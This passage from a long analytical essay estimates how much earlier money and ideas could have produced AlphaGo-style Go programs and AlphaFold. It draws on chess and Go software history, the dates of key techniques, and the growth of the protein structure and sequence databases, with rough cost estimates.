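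If the commenter's report is right and applies to a network of this size, a well-equipped 1997 PC could have played at around 5 dan. That is about ten grades above Handtalk, the best program that year, and other programs didn't reach that level until about 2012. The software gap would then be about fifteen years, similar to the gap in chess or somewhat larger. This estimate relies on one unverified comment, and the commenter did not say which network he meant.

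A sponsor with more money could have used KLAT2, the $41,000 cluster from 2000. At its tested speed, it could have evaluated this network almost four times a second. That allows nearly 700 evaluations in three minutes, more than KataGo used for the longest searches in its early self-play. Only test games could show whether this would have been enough to beat the best professionals.

A proper test would run KataGo networks of several sizes, limited to the speed and memory of machines from, for example, 1997, 2005 and 2010. The networks would play the leading Go programs of each year on the same hardware, and games against human players with established ranks would anchor the ratings. The old programs would then play on modern machines. The test would include small networks because one that fits an old computer well may beat a much larger one that the computer can barely run.

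### The computing hidden in a finished program

These experiments start with a finished program, so they leave out the computation needed to produce it. A Pentium II that took a minute to evaluate one Go position would have needed at least 20,000 years to train KataGo. Even if one cheap computer could have run the trained network, a sponsor who had only the method would still have faced the training costs described in the previous section.

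Stockfish 8 has no neural network to train, but its developers used a great deal of computing to test changes in thousands of very fast games, keeping the changes that helped. A contributor to Lejeune's 2016 thread pointed out that a slow Pentium taking 30 seconds a move examines about as many positions as Stockfish does in these test games. Developers with modern computers had therefore been unintentionally tuning the program for conditions close to those on a 1990s PC.

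On that Pentium, a 60-move game at 30 seconds a move takes an hour, and a thousand games take six weeks. Testing hundreds of small changes at a thousand games each would have taken a programmer in 1994 decades. More money would have helped, since a thousand PCs could play a thousand games in an hour. But a sponsor would have had to realise that mass testing was worth paying for, when the obvious way to spend money on computer chess was to build a faster machine.

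Christiano wanted his experiment to exclude knowledge that took more computing to produce than the older team had available, such as endgame tables and rules learned from huge numbers of games. Endgame tables are easy to remove, but nobody can remove the effects of twenty years of testing from Stockfish's rules. The ten-year gap therefore overstates how far better programming alone could have taken a team in the 1990s.

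### A gap in a field that people had not neglected

Chess is a useful comparison for Go because programmers worked on it continuously. The first complete program dates from about 1957. Companies sold competing programs, IBM built Deep Blue, and the Swedish Chess Computer Association has published ratings since 1984. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in those ratings between 1984 and 2018 that equalled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The most notable jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress, and Hippke thinks it is an artefact of the rating list.

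Even so, chess had a software gap of ten years or more. Better programs were possible on the existing machines, but people who were trying hard to write them had not yet worked out how. Any field in which programmers keep making improvements will show a gap like this in hindsight. If KataGo could have played strong Go on a 1997 computer, that alone wouldn't prove that Go had been underfunded.

A gap much larger than the one in chess would be better evidence of neglect, but chess may be an unusual field to compare against. Another commenter on Christiano's post objected that people study chess because its record is long and smooth, which selects for a field that advanced through many small tricks without a great breakthrough. Christiano replied that machine learning also advances by slowly accumulating small tricks.

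It is also unclear how well funded chess programming was. Christiano offered $100 to $1,000 in his post for a plausible estimate of the total investment in it. IBM spent its money on one specialised machine, and volunteers working on Stockfish made much of the later progress. If chess software was also short of money, that delayed some of its progress, and its ten-year gap might have been smaller with more funding.

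## When the ideas behind AlphaGo became available

A sponsor who didn't already know AlphaGo's methods would have needed researchers to find them first. The main ones are learning from self-play, convolutional networks (which scan a grid with small, reusable sets of weights) and Monte Carlo tree search. Researchers had applied the first two to Go by 1994 and had the third by 2006. But none of these methods alone could beat good players on the full board, and researchers didn't have a network that predicted experts' moves well until December 2014.

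### Self-play in the early 1990s

The first big success of self-play was in backgammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a small neural network that estimated who would win from a given position. It chose moves for both sides, starting from random play, and learned from the games. TD-Gammon ran on an IBM workstation, according to Tech Monitor.

The learning rule compares each prediction with the next one. If Y(t) is the predicted result after t moves and w stands for the network's weights, then

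w(t+1) − w(t) = α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × Σ λ^(t−k) × ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

When a position turns out better than the previous prediction implied, the rule raises the estimates for the positions that led to it. ∇Y(k) gives the direction in which to change each weight, α sets the size of the change, and λ sets how quickly the correction fades for earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next prediction.

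After 200,000 games, a network with 40 internal units and no backgammon knowledge played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from experts' games. Tesauro then added hand-designed inputs. In late 1991 this version lost to three leading players by only 13 points over 51 games, and a later one lost a 40-game session against a former world champion by a single point.

These runs used very little computation. The network had about 8,000 weights and chose among roughly 20 moves at a time, so 200,000 games of normal length take around 4 × 10^12 operations. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui took about a hundred million times as many. Tesauro also found early evidence that larger networks would do better. In his experiments on simplified positions, self-play networks kept improving as he added units, whereas networks trained on a fixed set of expert examples eventually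 stopped improving.

Tesauro expected this to be harder to repeat in Go. Backgammon's dice force a program to explore many kinds of position, while a Go program playing itself can get stuck in a narrow range of bad play. Small changes in a backgammon position usually make small changes to the chance of winning, which is much less true in Go. A backgammon network can also learn useful rules early on by giving each piece a fixed value for its location, but the value of a Go stone depends heavily on the stones around it.

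In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994), Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski trained networks to play Go on a 9 by 9 board. Their first network connected every input to every internal unit, as Tesauro's backgammon network had, and needed 659,000 games of self-play to surpass Wally, a weak free program. They then built a convolutional network that predicted who would own each point on the board at the end, instead of only the final score. It surpassed Wally after 3,000 games.

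Better design thus cut the computing needed by a factor of about 220. If the price of computing falls tenfold every four years, cheaper hardware would have taken more than nine years to deliver the same saving. KataGo also predicts ownership, an idea Wu credits to a 2018 program, but it had already been used in Go 24 years before that.

Another of their networks, with fewer than 500 weights and 3,000 games against other programs, beat a commercial program set to a low level. They mentioned human games from an internet Go server, which they had begun to explore, as a further source of progress. Another was a 1993 program by Bernd Brügmann that chose moves by playing semi-random games to the end. A single short paper in 1994 therefore discussed self-play, convolutional networks, human game records and Monte Carlo play.

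Markus Enzenberger's NeuroGo, first described in 1996, also learned from self-play. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that NeuroGo matched GNU Go, a standard program, on the small board but reached only about 13 kyu on the full one.

More money in the mid-1990s would have allowed larger networks and more games, but it probably would not have produced a strong program. Schraudolph and colleagues found that networks learned faster from playing a competent opponent than from playing themselves, and no strong Go program existed for them to play. AlphaGo Zero later avoided this problem by learning from its own searches, but researchers in the mid-1990s did not have a search method that worked well in Go.

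### Tree search in 2006

Brügmann's program rated a move by the average result of many simulated games that started with it. Schraudolph and colleagues called its play respectable but inefficient. A program that divides its simulated games evenly among the possible moves wastes most of them on obviously bad ones, and it also evaluates moves as if the opponent will reply badly.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published ways to fix both faults by building a tree of moves and replies. Kocsis and Szepesvári's version picks, at each position in the tree, the move with the highest value of

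average result + C × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of games simulated from the position, n is the number that tried the move, and C sets how much the program explores. The second term is an exploration bonus like AlphaGo's, but without a policy network to favour promising moves. As the games pile up on the best replies, the average approaches the result against good play.

The formula came from the mathematics of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Neither group needed an expensive computer or had to collect data to devise it. Tree search is the AlphaGo ingredient that a sponsor could most plausibly have got earlier by hiring more people, since thirteen years passed between Brügmann's program and the introduction of tree search.

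On slow machines, a tree search based on simulated games might still have looked unpromising. Tian and Zhu (2015) report about 1,000 simulated games a second for each thread of a 2.8 GHz processor in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. Going by clock speed alone, a 200 MHz PC from 1997 would have managed about 70 a second, or roughly 2,000 in half a minute. With so few games, a first, unrefined version would probably have lost to Handtalk, the best hand-written program of that year, and its inventor might have dropped the idea. A funded team could have bought more processors or tested the idea on the small board, where games are shorter. An earlier date of around 2000 seems possible, if somebody had thought of the idea.

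### Predicting expert moves, 2008 and 2014

In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained small convolutional networks to predict professionals' moves. The best single network predicted 34.6% of them correctly, no better than the 35% Coulom had achieved for Crazy Stone with a large collection of common stone patterns. The network could not play Go at any reasonable level.

Two groups returned to the idea in late 2014. Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, wrote *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). Maddison and colleagues, including Sutskever, were mostly at DeepMind and Google, and learned of the Edinburgh work only after finishing their own.

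| Network | Layers | Operations per position (estimated) | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Nair, 2008 | 2 | under 10 million | 34.6% | too weak to play |
| Maddison and colleagues, smallest | 3 | about 15 million | 37.5% | 3% |
| Maddison and colleagues, wider | 3 | 300–400 million | 48.0% | 62% |
| Clark and Storkey | 8 | about 320 million | 41–44% | 85–91% |
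| Maddison and colleagues, largest | 12 | 1.3 billion | 55.2% | 97% |

The groups used different collections of games, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But within Maddison and colleagues' experiments, larger networks did better. Their smallest network was about as good as the one from 2008. Making it eight times wider while keeping its three layers took it from losing almost every game to winning most of them. The largest network predicted moves about as accurately as Aja Huang, one of the researchers and a 6-dan amateur, who got 52% right on a sample.

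The 2008 network had fewer than 10,000 weights, so a single PC could have trained it. Clark and Storkey trained theirs for four days on one GTX 780, a graphics card for video games. Maddison and colleagues used 50 GPUs.

The larger network was probably within reach in 2008, when Sutskever and Nair published. Going by specifications, the GTX 780 is a little over four times as fast as the GTX 280 of 2008, so Clark and Storkey's run would have taken about two and a half weeks on a single GTX 280. Professional games were also available, since Sutskever and Nair had trained on an earlier edition of one of the collections that Clark and Storkey used. A programmer would have had to write much of the software, and each failed experiment would have taken longer on the slower card, but overcoming these obstacles didn't require a rich sponsor or six years of cheaper chips.

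Expectations seem to have mattered more. According to Maddison and colleagues, many researchers had concluded that no network could learn to judge Go moves or positions well. In 2003 a team led by Erik van der Werf trained a network that predicted 25% of professional moves. GNU Go beat it consistently, and the team took this as confirmation that move prediction alone could not produce a strong player.

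Accuracy at predicting expert moves, the usual measure of success, was also misleading. By 2013, other researchers had reached 41% with hand-built features, but their systems played badly. Clark and Storkey's smaller network predicted only 37% of moves, yet it beat GNU Go in about 70% of games. They suspected that earlier predictors had learned to play near the previous move, which works well for predicting expert moves but badly in a real game. When Sutskever and Nair withheld the previous moves from one of their networks, its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8%. Clark and Storkey never supplied those moves. Their explanation can't be complete, because Maddison and colleagues did supply them to a larger network, and it still played well.

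A sponsor who paid for bigger networks here would have seen steady improvement. In Maddison and colleagues' main experiments, every increase in network size improved both prediction and play, and Clark and Storkey found that running time was their main limit. This is the best evidence in the history of AlphaGo's ideas that money could have produced one of them sooner, perhaps in 2009 or 2010.

Such a network would not have looked like a breakthrough at first. Clark and Storkey estimated that their network played at 4 to 5 kyu, while tree search programs were already much stronger and improving every year. Someone would have had to see that the network was most useful for guiding the search.

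### How much the new training methods mattered

Between 2010 and 2015, researchers found several ways to make networks with many layers easier to train. If AlphaGo depended on these methods, a bigger budget in 2008 would not have been enough to build it. The Go experiments suggest that most of the methods were helpful but not essential.

One of these ideas was the rectifier, a function that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. It replaced smoother functions such as tanh, which can weaken the training signal as it passes back through many layers. Clark and Storkey found it only slightly better than tanh. They did not use dropout, a 2012 method that randomly switches off units during training to stop a network from memorising its examples, partly because memorisation was not their main problem. Maddison and colleagues' network also memorised very little. Both groups had millions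 of expert moves and relied largely on ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

The residual network adds shortcuts so that a signal can skip layers. Its inventors published it in December 2015, two months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, so that match did not depend on it. Tian and Zhu found that it made training converge faster. AlphaGo Zero and KataGo later used much deeper networks of this type, and their strength might have been difficult to reach without residual networks.

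Clark and Storkey's comparison with tanh comes from their eight-layer experiments and may not hold for deeper networks. A twelve-layer network might have failed to train in 2008 for reasons that would have taken a team a year or two to work out. But the three-layer network in the table also beat GNU Go, and three-layer networks were not hard to train in 2008.

Progress in image recognition did give researchers a reason to try. In the two years after AlexNet's success, new designs cut the error rate on the same test from 15.3% to 7.0%. Maddison and colleagues cite these results as grounds for expecting success in other "visual" problems such as Go. Sutskever worked on the small Go network, then on AlexNet, which changed people's expectations, and then on the large Go network.

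Go would also have been a good place to make the same discovery independently, because the moves in recorded games can serve as training labels, whereas image researchers had to pay people to label photographs.

### Darkforest and Zen before the announcement

After the 2014 papers came out, small teams progressed quickly. In April 2015 Detlef Schmicker released a trained move-prediction network to a mailing list for Go programmers. According to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu began developing Darkforest for Facebook in May.

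Darkforest's network had 12 layers and trained for about two weeks on four GPUs. Tian and Zhu made it predict the next three moves instead of one. This raised its accuracy on the next move only slightly, to about 57%, compared with 55% for Maddison and colleagues' network. Yet their best network, without any search of its own, won 73% of games against Pachi, a tree search program that simulated 100,000 games per move. Maddison and colleagues' network had won 11%. The training data and other settings also differed, so predicting three moves does not explain the whole gain.

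The network alone reached 3 dan on the KGS server by late 2015. With tree search added, it held 5 dan, level with the best commercial programs. It came third in the server's January 2016 tournament, and Tian and Zhu say it would have won if a time-management fault had not made it lose a winning game against Zen. Brundage notes that an experimental version of Zen was briefly ranked 7 dan that January, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks.

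DeepMind did not announce the Fan Hui result until late January, so at least two other programs had been making progress independently with the same combination of networks and search, one of them with a team of one or two people. When several groups reach an idea at about the same time, its ingredients have usually become available to all of them, and the idea does not need a uniquely gifted or well-funded team. On this reading, DeepMind's money sped up something that was already coming.

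But Darkforest wasn't independent of DeepMind. Tian and Zhu used the same collection of KGS games as Maddison and colleagues, followed their method of encoding players' ranks, and compared results with theirs. Clark and Storkey's work is better evidence that the field was ready, since they reached the central idea independently and used only one graphics card. Even so, it shows only that the necessary ingredients were available by 2014. With so few people looking, those ingredients may have been available for years before that.

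The other programs were also a long way behind. Darkforest won one game and lost one against a Korean 6-dan professional who gave it four handicap stones, while AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap. AlphaGo on a single machine was about 960 Elo points, or four amateur grades, above Crazy Stone. It used 8 GPUs while Darkforest used 44, so hardware can't explain the gap. Brundage thought the recent programs had slightly narrowed AlphaGo's lead. Even if Zen had held a stable 7-dan rank, it would have been about two grades below single-machine AlphaGo.

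Above all, Darkforest lacked a value network. Its policy network was about as accurate as AlphaGo's, and AlphaGo without its value network was only about 490 Elo points above Crazy Stone. The remaining difference came from how AlphaGo used its policy network and from better engineering.

Tian and Zhu might have closed some of the gap themselves. In their plans for future work, they suggested adjusting the network whenever the search found a better move than the network had proposed. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published more than a year later, learned in much the same way. They also suggested training one network to choose moves and another to judge positions. Proposing these methods was far easier than making them work, and AlphaGo's success had given them good reason to consider such methods. Still, without DeepMind, a program of professional strength would probably have appeared within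 a few years of 2016.

### Ideas that need scale to show their worth

Some methods look useless until a large enough computer runs them. If most of AlphaGo's methods were like this, researchers in 2005 could have had the right idea, tested it and reasonably abandoned it.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined this question in language models in their 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations they tested in small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature kept the total below a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older design grew with the amount of computing.

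Move prediction in Go was similar. A neural network of the size that Sutskever and Nair used predicted moves no better than a list of stone patterns, but one fifty or a hundred times larger was far better. Anyone who compared the two methods in 2008 with a network of convenient size would have had little reason to prefer the network.

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, also from 2025, points the other way. He catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading language models and estimated how much computing their inventors had needed. About half would have been possible with no more than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model that used very little computing by the standards of modern AI.

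Barnett's result transfers poorly to early Go research. Training GPT-2 took on the order of 10^21 operations, about as many as training the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and hundreds of times as many as the largest known training run of 2007, so an experiment that looks small in 2025 would have been enormous in 2007. His estimates also cover innovations that worked, but a team searching for a method also needs computing for the ideas that fail. Gundlach and colleagues' general point transfers better, because it requires only that a method's advantage can grow with scale. Their multiples are for language models and can't be used to estimate how much computing a Go idea needed.

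Clark and Storkey's Go experiment needed one graphics card, so there was enough computing power to run it in 2008. AlphaGo's value network was trained on 30 million games. Playing that many games, at 200 moves each, with a network the size of Maddison and colleagues' would have taken about 8 × 10^18 operations. This would have cost less than $1,000 at the 2008 prices estimated earlier. Training the value network would have cost extra, but not enough to deter a serious sponsor.

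The ideas were hard to reach early because they built on one another. Self-play games are useful for training a value network only if the players are reasonably good, so a good policy network had to come first. The policy network was much more useful after 2006, when there was a tree search for it to guide. A funded team that started in 2006 could have tried larger policy networks by 2009 or 2010 and a value network a year or two later. It would then have had all the ideas by around 2011 or 2012, three or four years before DeepMind had them working together. This estimate assumes that somebody on the team kept making the networks bigger when most people in the field expected them to fail.

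## When protein databases became large enough

A team working on Go could make its own training data through self-play, but a team working on proteins could not, because only laboratory work shows what shape a protein really has. AlphaFold depended on two kinds of data that biologists had spent decades collecting. Solved structures are the correct answers the network learns from in training. Sequences supply the multiple sequence alignments (MSAs) that it needs both in training and for each new prediction.

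The structure and sequence databases grew at very different speeds. By the mid-2000s, the PDB probably held enough structures to train a good network. The sequence databases took longer to become large enough, and for many proteins they held too few related sequences to compare until well into the 2010s.

### Thousands of structures and billions of sequences

| Year | Structures in the PDB | Protein sequences in UniProt or its forerunners |
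|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 3,812 | tens of thousands |
| 2000 | 13,583 | hundreds of thousands |
| 2005 | 34,014 | 1.9 million (May) |
| 2010 | 69,486 | roughly 10–15 million (interpolated) |
| 2015 | 114,295 | 80 million (October 2014) |
| 2020 | 172,815 | 189 million |

The structure counts are year-end totals from *PDB Statistics*, published by RCSB PDB, the American organisation that helps run the archive. The 2005 size of UniProt, the main public collection of protein sequences, comes from *High precision multi-genome scale reannotation of enzyme function by EFICAz*, and its 2014 size comes from the database's own report, *UniProt* (2014). The 2010 figure is estimated by assuming steady growth between 2005 and 2014.

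Between 2005 and 2020, the number of structures grew fivefold and the number of sequences a hundredfold. Structures come from slow experiments. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers have to get a protein to form a regular crystal before they can measure it, and no recipe works for every protein. RCSB PDB reports that crystallography supplied 3,275 of the 3,812 structures in the archive in 1995 and still accounted for close to nine in ten in 2010. The archive grew because more laboratories did this work each year. They released 941 structures in 1995, 5,334 in 2005 and 14,006 in 2020.

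A new generation of machines cut the cost of reading a million bases of DNA from about $1,000 in 2005 to less than $1 by the end of 2010. Programs can translate DNA into protein sequences automatically, so every new genome added thousands of proteins to the databases. By 2014, genome projects supplied most of UniProt's new sequences, and the collection had doubled within a year.

The useful gain was smaller than the raw counts suggest, though, because a growing share of the new entries were exact copies of sequences UniProt already had, which give AlphaFold no new information. The copies often came from closely related strains of bacteria. In March 2015 UniProt removed many of them, which caused the sharp drop in the growth chart in *Automated assessment of biological database assertions using the scientific literature*.

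Metagenomics was the other big source of sequences. Researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents without growing the organisms first. Most microbes have never been grown in a laboratory, so this method finds proteins that ordinary genome projects miss. For AlphaFold 2, Jumper and colleagues searched the December 2018 edition of MGnify, a metagenomic database, and the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), which covers 2.2 billion sequences. BFD's makers combined the November 2017 edition of UniProt with catalogues from soil and the sea and a metagenomic collection dated May 2017.

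### How few structures are enough

Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing how AlphaFold 2 would have performed with the smaller protein databases of earlier years. For *OpenFold*, their academic rebuild of AlphaFold 2, they drew random subsets of 17,000, 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 chains from a full training set of about 132,000 different PDB protein chains, and trained a new network from scratch on each. They left out the predicted structures that AlphaFold 2 also trains on, because a network trained on the whole archive had produced them.

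Every run lasted at least 7,000 training steps, which is enough to get through the early phase when accuracy rises rapidly, but far short of full training. The team then tested each network on nearly 200 proteins from CAMEO, a service that continuously checks predictions against new structures.

They scored the results with lDDT-Cα, which runs from 0 to 1. For each position in the chain, it measures the share of true distances to neighbouring positions that the prediction matches to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then averages the four shares. Unlike GDT_TS, it doesn't require laying one whole structure over the other, so a prediction with two correct halves at the wrong angle to each other still scores well.

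| Training chains | Share of the full set | lDDT-Cα |
|---|---|---|
| 132,000 | 100% | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 7.6% | just over 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.76% | 0.64 |

Removing more than 90% of the structures therefore lowered the score by about 0.02. The smallest set gave a clearly lower score, but it was still slightly above 0.62, the first AlphaFold's median at CASP13. The comparison with AlphaFold is loose because the two networks predicted different proteins.

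John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, cited this result in a June 2025 talk, *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*. He said AlphaFold 2 was at least as accurate as AlphaFold 1 even when trained on 1% of the data, so the research behind it "was worth a hundredfold" of the data. He credited the experiment to AlQuraishi's laboratory, so his statement is not independent evidence from DeepMind. The comparison is also only with AlphaFold 1's accuracy in 2018, and neither account claims that 1% of the structures was enough to reach AlphaFold 2's full accuracy.

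It is still unknown whether 10,000 chains would be enough for that. A fully trained OpenFold scores 0.90, compared with 0.83 for the best result in the table. The difference comes from much longer training and from the predicted structures, and a small training set might not support either. A network that sees the same 10,000 proteins for weeks may start to memorise them. The networks in the short runs also failed to learn some rarer structural features, though this barely affects the overall score.

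A bigger problem with using this result to judge what was possible in the past is that Ahdritz and colleagues cut the number of structures but left the MSAs alone. The network trained on 1,000 structures still had MSAs built from modern sequence databases for every protein. They point out that AlphaFold 2 mostly learns how to get from an MSA to a structure, and that a good MSA already contains much of the information needed. Some earlier methods predicted structures from patterns in MSAs without learning from any solved structures. A team in the 1990s might therefore have had enough structures, but the experiment didn't test whether they could have built the MSAs.

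### Old archives were less varied

A random sample of 10,000 chains from the modern archive is also a better training set than the 10,000 structures that existed around 2000. Biologists started with proteins that were medically interesting and easy to purify and crystallise, then solved many of them again with a mutation or a drug attached. At the end of 2000 the PDB held 13,583 structures but only 5,041 distinct proteins, by RCSB PDB's count of matching UniProt entries.

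Some kinds of protein entered the database late because the methods for determining their structures developed late. Electron microscopy, which can handle large complexes that do not crystallise, had contributed 21 structures by 2000 and 966 by 2015, according to the RCSB PDB. A random sample of today's database includes some electron microscopy structures, of which a team in 2000 would have had almost none.

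Ahdritz and colleagues also tested how much variety in the training data matters, using a catalogue that sorts protein parts into 1,385 topologies. A topology is the overall arrangement of a protein's helices and flat sheets and the order in which the chain connects them. The team set aside 100 topologies, trained networks on smaller and smaller shares of the rest, and tested every network on the same CAMEO proteins.

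| Share of the remaining topologies used for training | lDDT-Cα on CAMEO |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.786 |
| 10% (about 6,400 chains) | 0.678 |
| 5% (2,000 chains) | 0.567 |

Removing half the topologies from the training data lowered scores only a little, but removing 95% lowered them a lot. The network trained on 2,000 chains from a few topologies scored lower than the one trained on 1,000 chains picked at random. In a more extreme test, one network trained almost entirely on proteins made of helices and another almost entirely on proteins made of sheets. The helix network had 15,400 chains and scored 0.689, and the sheet network had 21,100 and scored 0.713. Both scored lower than the network trained on 10,000 mixed chains.

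If the archive of the early 2000s covered around half of the topologies known today, its lack of variety would have been a minor handicap. This estimate could be wrong in either direction because the real gaps were not random. Biologists found the most common shapes early, so the archive would have covered a typical new protein well. But a network trained on an early archive would probably have done worse on proteins that sit in cell membranes, which are hard to crystallise.

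Leaving one kind of structure out of the training data can also remove a specific ability. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé retrained with only one shape for each protein that can take several. The retrained model predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly, mostly where they differed slightly or moderately from the shape it was trained on, and it failed consistently on proteins that refold into something very different. This matters less here because CASP mainly tests the prediction of a single structure.

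### How many relatives a protein needs

Jumper and colleagues measured how AlphaFold 2's accuracy depends on the depth of the MSA, using proteins solved after its training data ended. They did not simply count the rows. Near-copies add little information, so they weighted the sequences to give an effective number, with a threshold of 80% identity. In the usual form of this weighting,

effective number = sum over all sequences of 1 / (number of sequences at least 80% identical to it, including itself)

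The team counted each group of near-identical sequences as one and substantially different sequences separately. They did this for each position in the protein, ignoring gaps in the table, and took the median.

The network's accuracy fell substantially when the multiple sequence alignment (MSA) had fewer than about 30 effective sequences, while adding more sequences beyond about 100 brought only small gains. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the MSA to find roughly the right shape early on, and can then refine that shape without relying on it much. Whether the databases of an earlier year were large enough therefore depends mainly on how many proteins had at least 30 or so effective sequences.

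They also ran a test that removes part of the recent data. They predicted the CASP14 proteins again with the same trained networks but smaller databases:

| Databases removed | Mean loss (GDT) |
|---|---|
| BFD | 0.4 |
| MGnify | 0.7 |
| both | 6.1 |

Either metagenomic collection could largely replace the other, but removing both lowered accuracy by an average of 6.1 points. Most proteins hardly changed, and a few lost more than 20 points. If the affected proteins lost 20 to 40 points each and the others lost nothing, then 15–30% of the proteins depended on metagenomic data.

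Even so, the loss is small next to the gain of about 27 points between the first and second AlphaFold in CASP's hardest category. Subtracting 6 points, or even 12, would leave most of that gain. In *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) lists metagenomic data as one of many contributing factors, along with others such as better data engineering.

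This test removes the metagenomic databases, BFD and MGnify, but it doesn't recreate the sequence data available in 2010. The networks had already trained with the metagenomic data, and at prediction time they still had a January 2020 edition of UniProt's sequences.

Older methods needed far more sequences per protein, so metagenomics made a bigger difference to them. The review *Co-evolution techniques are reshaping the way we do structural bioinformatics* cites an earlier estimate that only about 25% of the families in Pfam, a catalogue of protein families, had enough sequences for reliable results. In 2017 Sergey Ovchinnikov, David Baker and colleagues added more than two billion metagenomic sequences and searched them for relatives of the families that had too few. According to *How much metagenome data is needed for protein structure prediction*, they could then predict structures for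 614 families that had none.

More sequences did not always help, and where they came from also mattered. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Fueling ab initio folding with marine metagenomics enables structure and function predictions*, searched 97 million genes from ocean samples. Of the 5,721 Pfam families without a solved structure, 2,801 had at least one relative in the ocean data, but one relative is far short of 30, and the team modelled only 27 families. However, Ovchinnikov and colleagues could not solve those 27 with twenty times as many sequences, mostly from the gut.

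### Turning the experiments into dates

The simplest way to estimate when the PDB had enough structures is to take the smallest adequate training set and look up when the archive reached that size. Suppose 10,000 chains are enough. By RCSB PDB's count, the archive passed 10,000 protein structures during 2000, but many were repeats, and it had only half as many distinct proteins. By 2004, it had 11,018 distinct proteins.

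The later date is the better estimate, though it may be slightly too late. The 132,000 chains in the full set include mutants and fragments of the same protein, so a random 10,000 of them contain fewer than 10,000 distinct proteins. However, the old archive was less varied, which suggests a later date. Enough structures to train a network to the 0.81 level were therefore available by about 2004, give or take a few years. If full accuracy needs two or three times as many proteins, the date moves to around 2010, when the PDB had 27,915.

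For the 1,000-chain network, the same method gives 1994, when there were 1,074 distinct proteins. The method fails here because the sequence databases in 1994 were thousands of times smaller than the ones OpenFold used, so the MSAs would have had too few sequences for any network to find patterns in them.

Dating the sequences takes another step, because the 30-sequence threshold applies to each protein and the databases report only totals. As a rough guide, suppose that every family grew in proportion to UniProt. Then

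depth in an earlier year = depth in 2020 × (UniProt's size then / 189 million)

and one can ask how deep a family had to be in 2020 to have had 30 sequences earlier.

| Year | Size of UniProt | Depth in 2020 of a family that had 30 sequences then |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.9 million | about 3,000 |
| 2010 | 10–15 million | about 380–570 |
| 2014 | 80 million | about 70 |

In 2005 only the largest families would have been deep enough. By 2010 a fairly large family would have been, and by 2014 even a modest one. The early rows probably understate family depth, because many later sequences were near-copies that add almost nothing to the effective number. The 2014 row overstates it, because that year's total included duplicates that UniProt later removed. Families also grew unevenly, with bacterial proteins far ahead of those found only in animals or plants.

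Protein databases had enough structures before they had enough sequences. A reasonable estimate is that the data were sufficient by about 2010 for a system that predicts the structures of large families well, and by about 2014 for one that works on most proteins. Matching AlphaFold 2's full CASP14 score required metagenomic collections that its builders assembled from 2017 and 2018 data. The 2010 date is the least certain because it rests on assumed growth and on short training runs with modern MSAs.

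A better test would be to train OpenFold separately on both databases as they stood at the end of 2004, 2010 and 2014, then measure each network's accuracy on proteins solved later. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU-hours, out of roughly 50,000 for the full run, so three short runs would use far less compute than the original project. The hard part would be rebuilding the old sequence collections and the MSAs from them.

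### What earlier data would have cost

Jumper puts the cost of solving one structure by experiment at around $100,000, with a year or two of somebody's work. At that price, a sponsor in 2000 who wanted 10,000 distinct proteins instead of 5,041 would have paid about

4,959 × $100,000 ≈ $500 million

to reach a size that the archive reached by itself within four years. That is at least twenty times the estimated computing cost of AlphaFold 2's final training run on 2000 hardware. The true bill could have been higher, as the sponsor would have wanted unusual proteins, which are harder to solve, and the laboratory methods of 2000 were slower. Bringing the 2005 archive up to the 136,161 structures that it held at the end of 2017 would have cost about $10 billion.

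Governments did try to buy structures in bulk, most notably through the American Protein Structure Initiative, which started in 2000. They had other reasons, and nobody then knew how many structures a network like AlphaFold's would need. Without the OpenFold results, a sponsor could easily have concluded that $500 million would be far too little.

Sequences were the better purchase. A typical bacterial gene is about 1,000 bases long, and reading a genome reliably means covering each base several times. With tenfold coverage, each new protein takes about 10,000 bases. Ten million extra proteins, enough to lift the UniProt of 2005 to roughly its 2010 size, would have taken 100 billion bases. At around $1,000 per million, the bill is

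100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million

for a gain of about five years. A deliberate effort could have done better than this by sampling many environments and skipping close relatives of organisms that biologists had already sequenced.

Sequencing a collection on the scale of BFD, with two billion proteins, would have cost about $20 billion at 2005 prices, which put it out of reach. By the end of 2010 the same sequencing would have cost less than $20 million, plus the cost of assembling and storing the data. A sponsor willing to spend tens of millions of dollars could therefore have had metagenomic data on this scale in the early 2010s, several years before anyone used it to predict structures in bulk.

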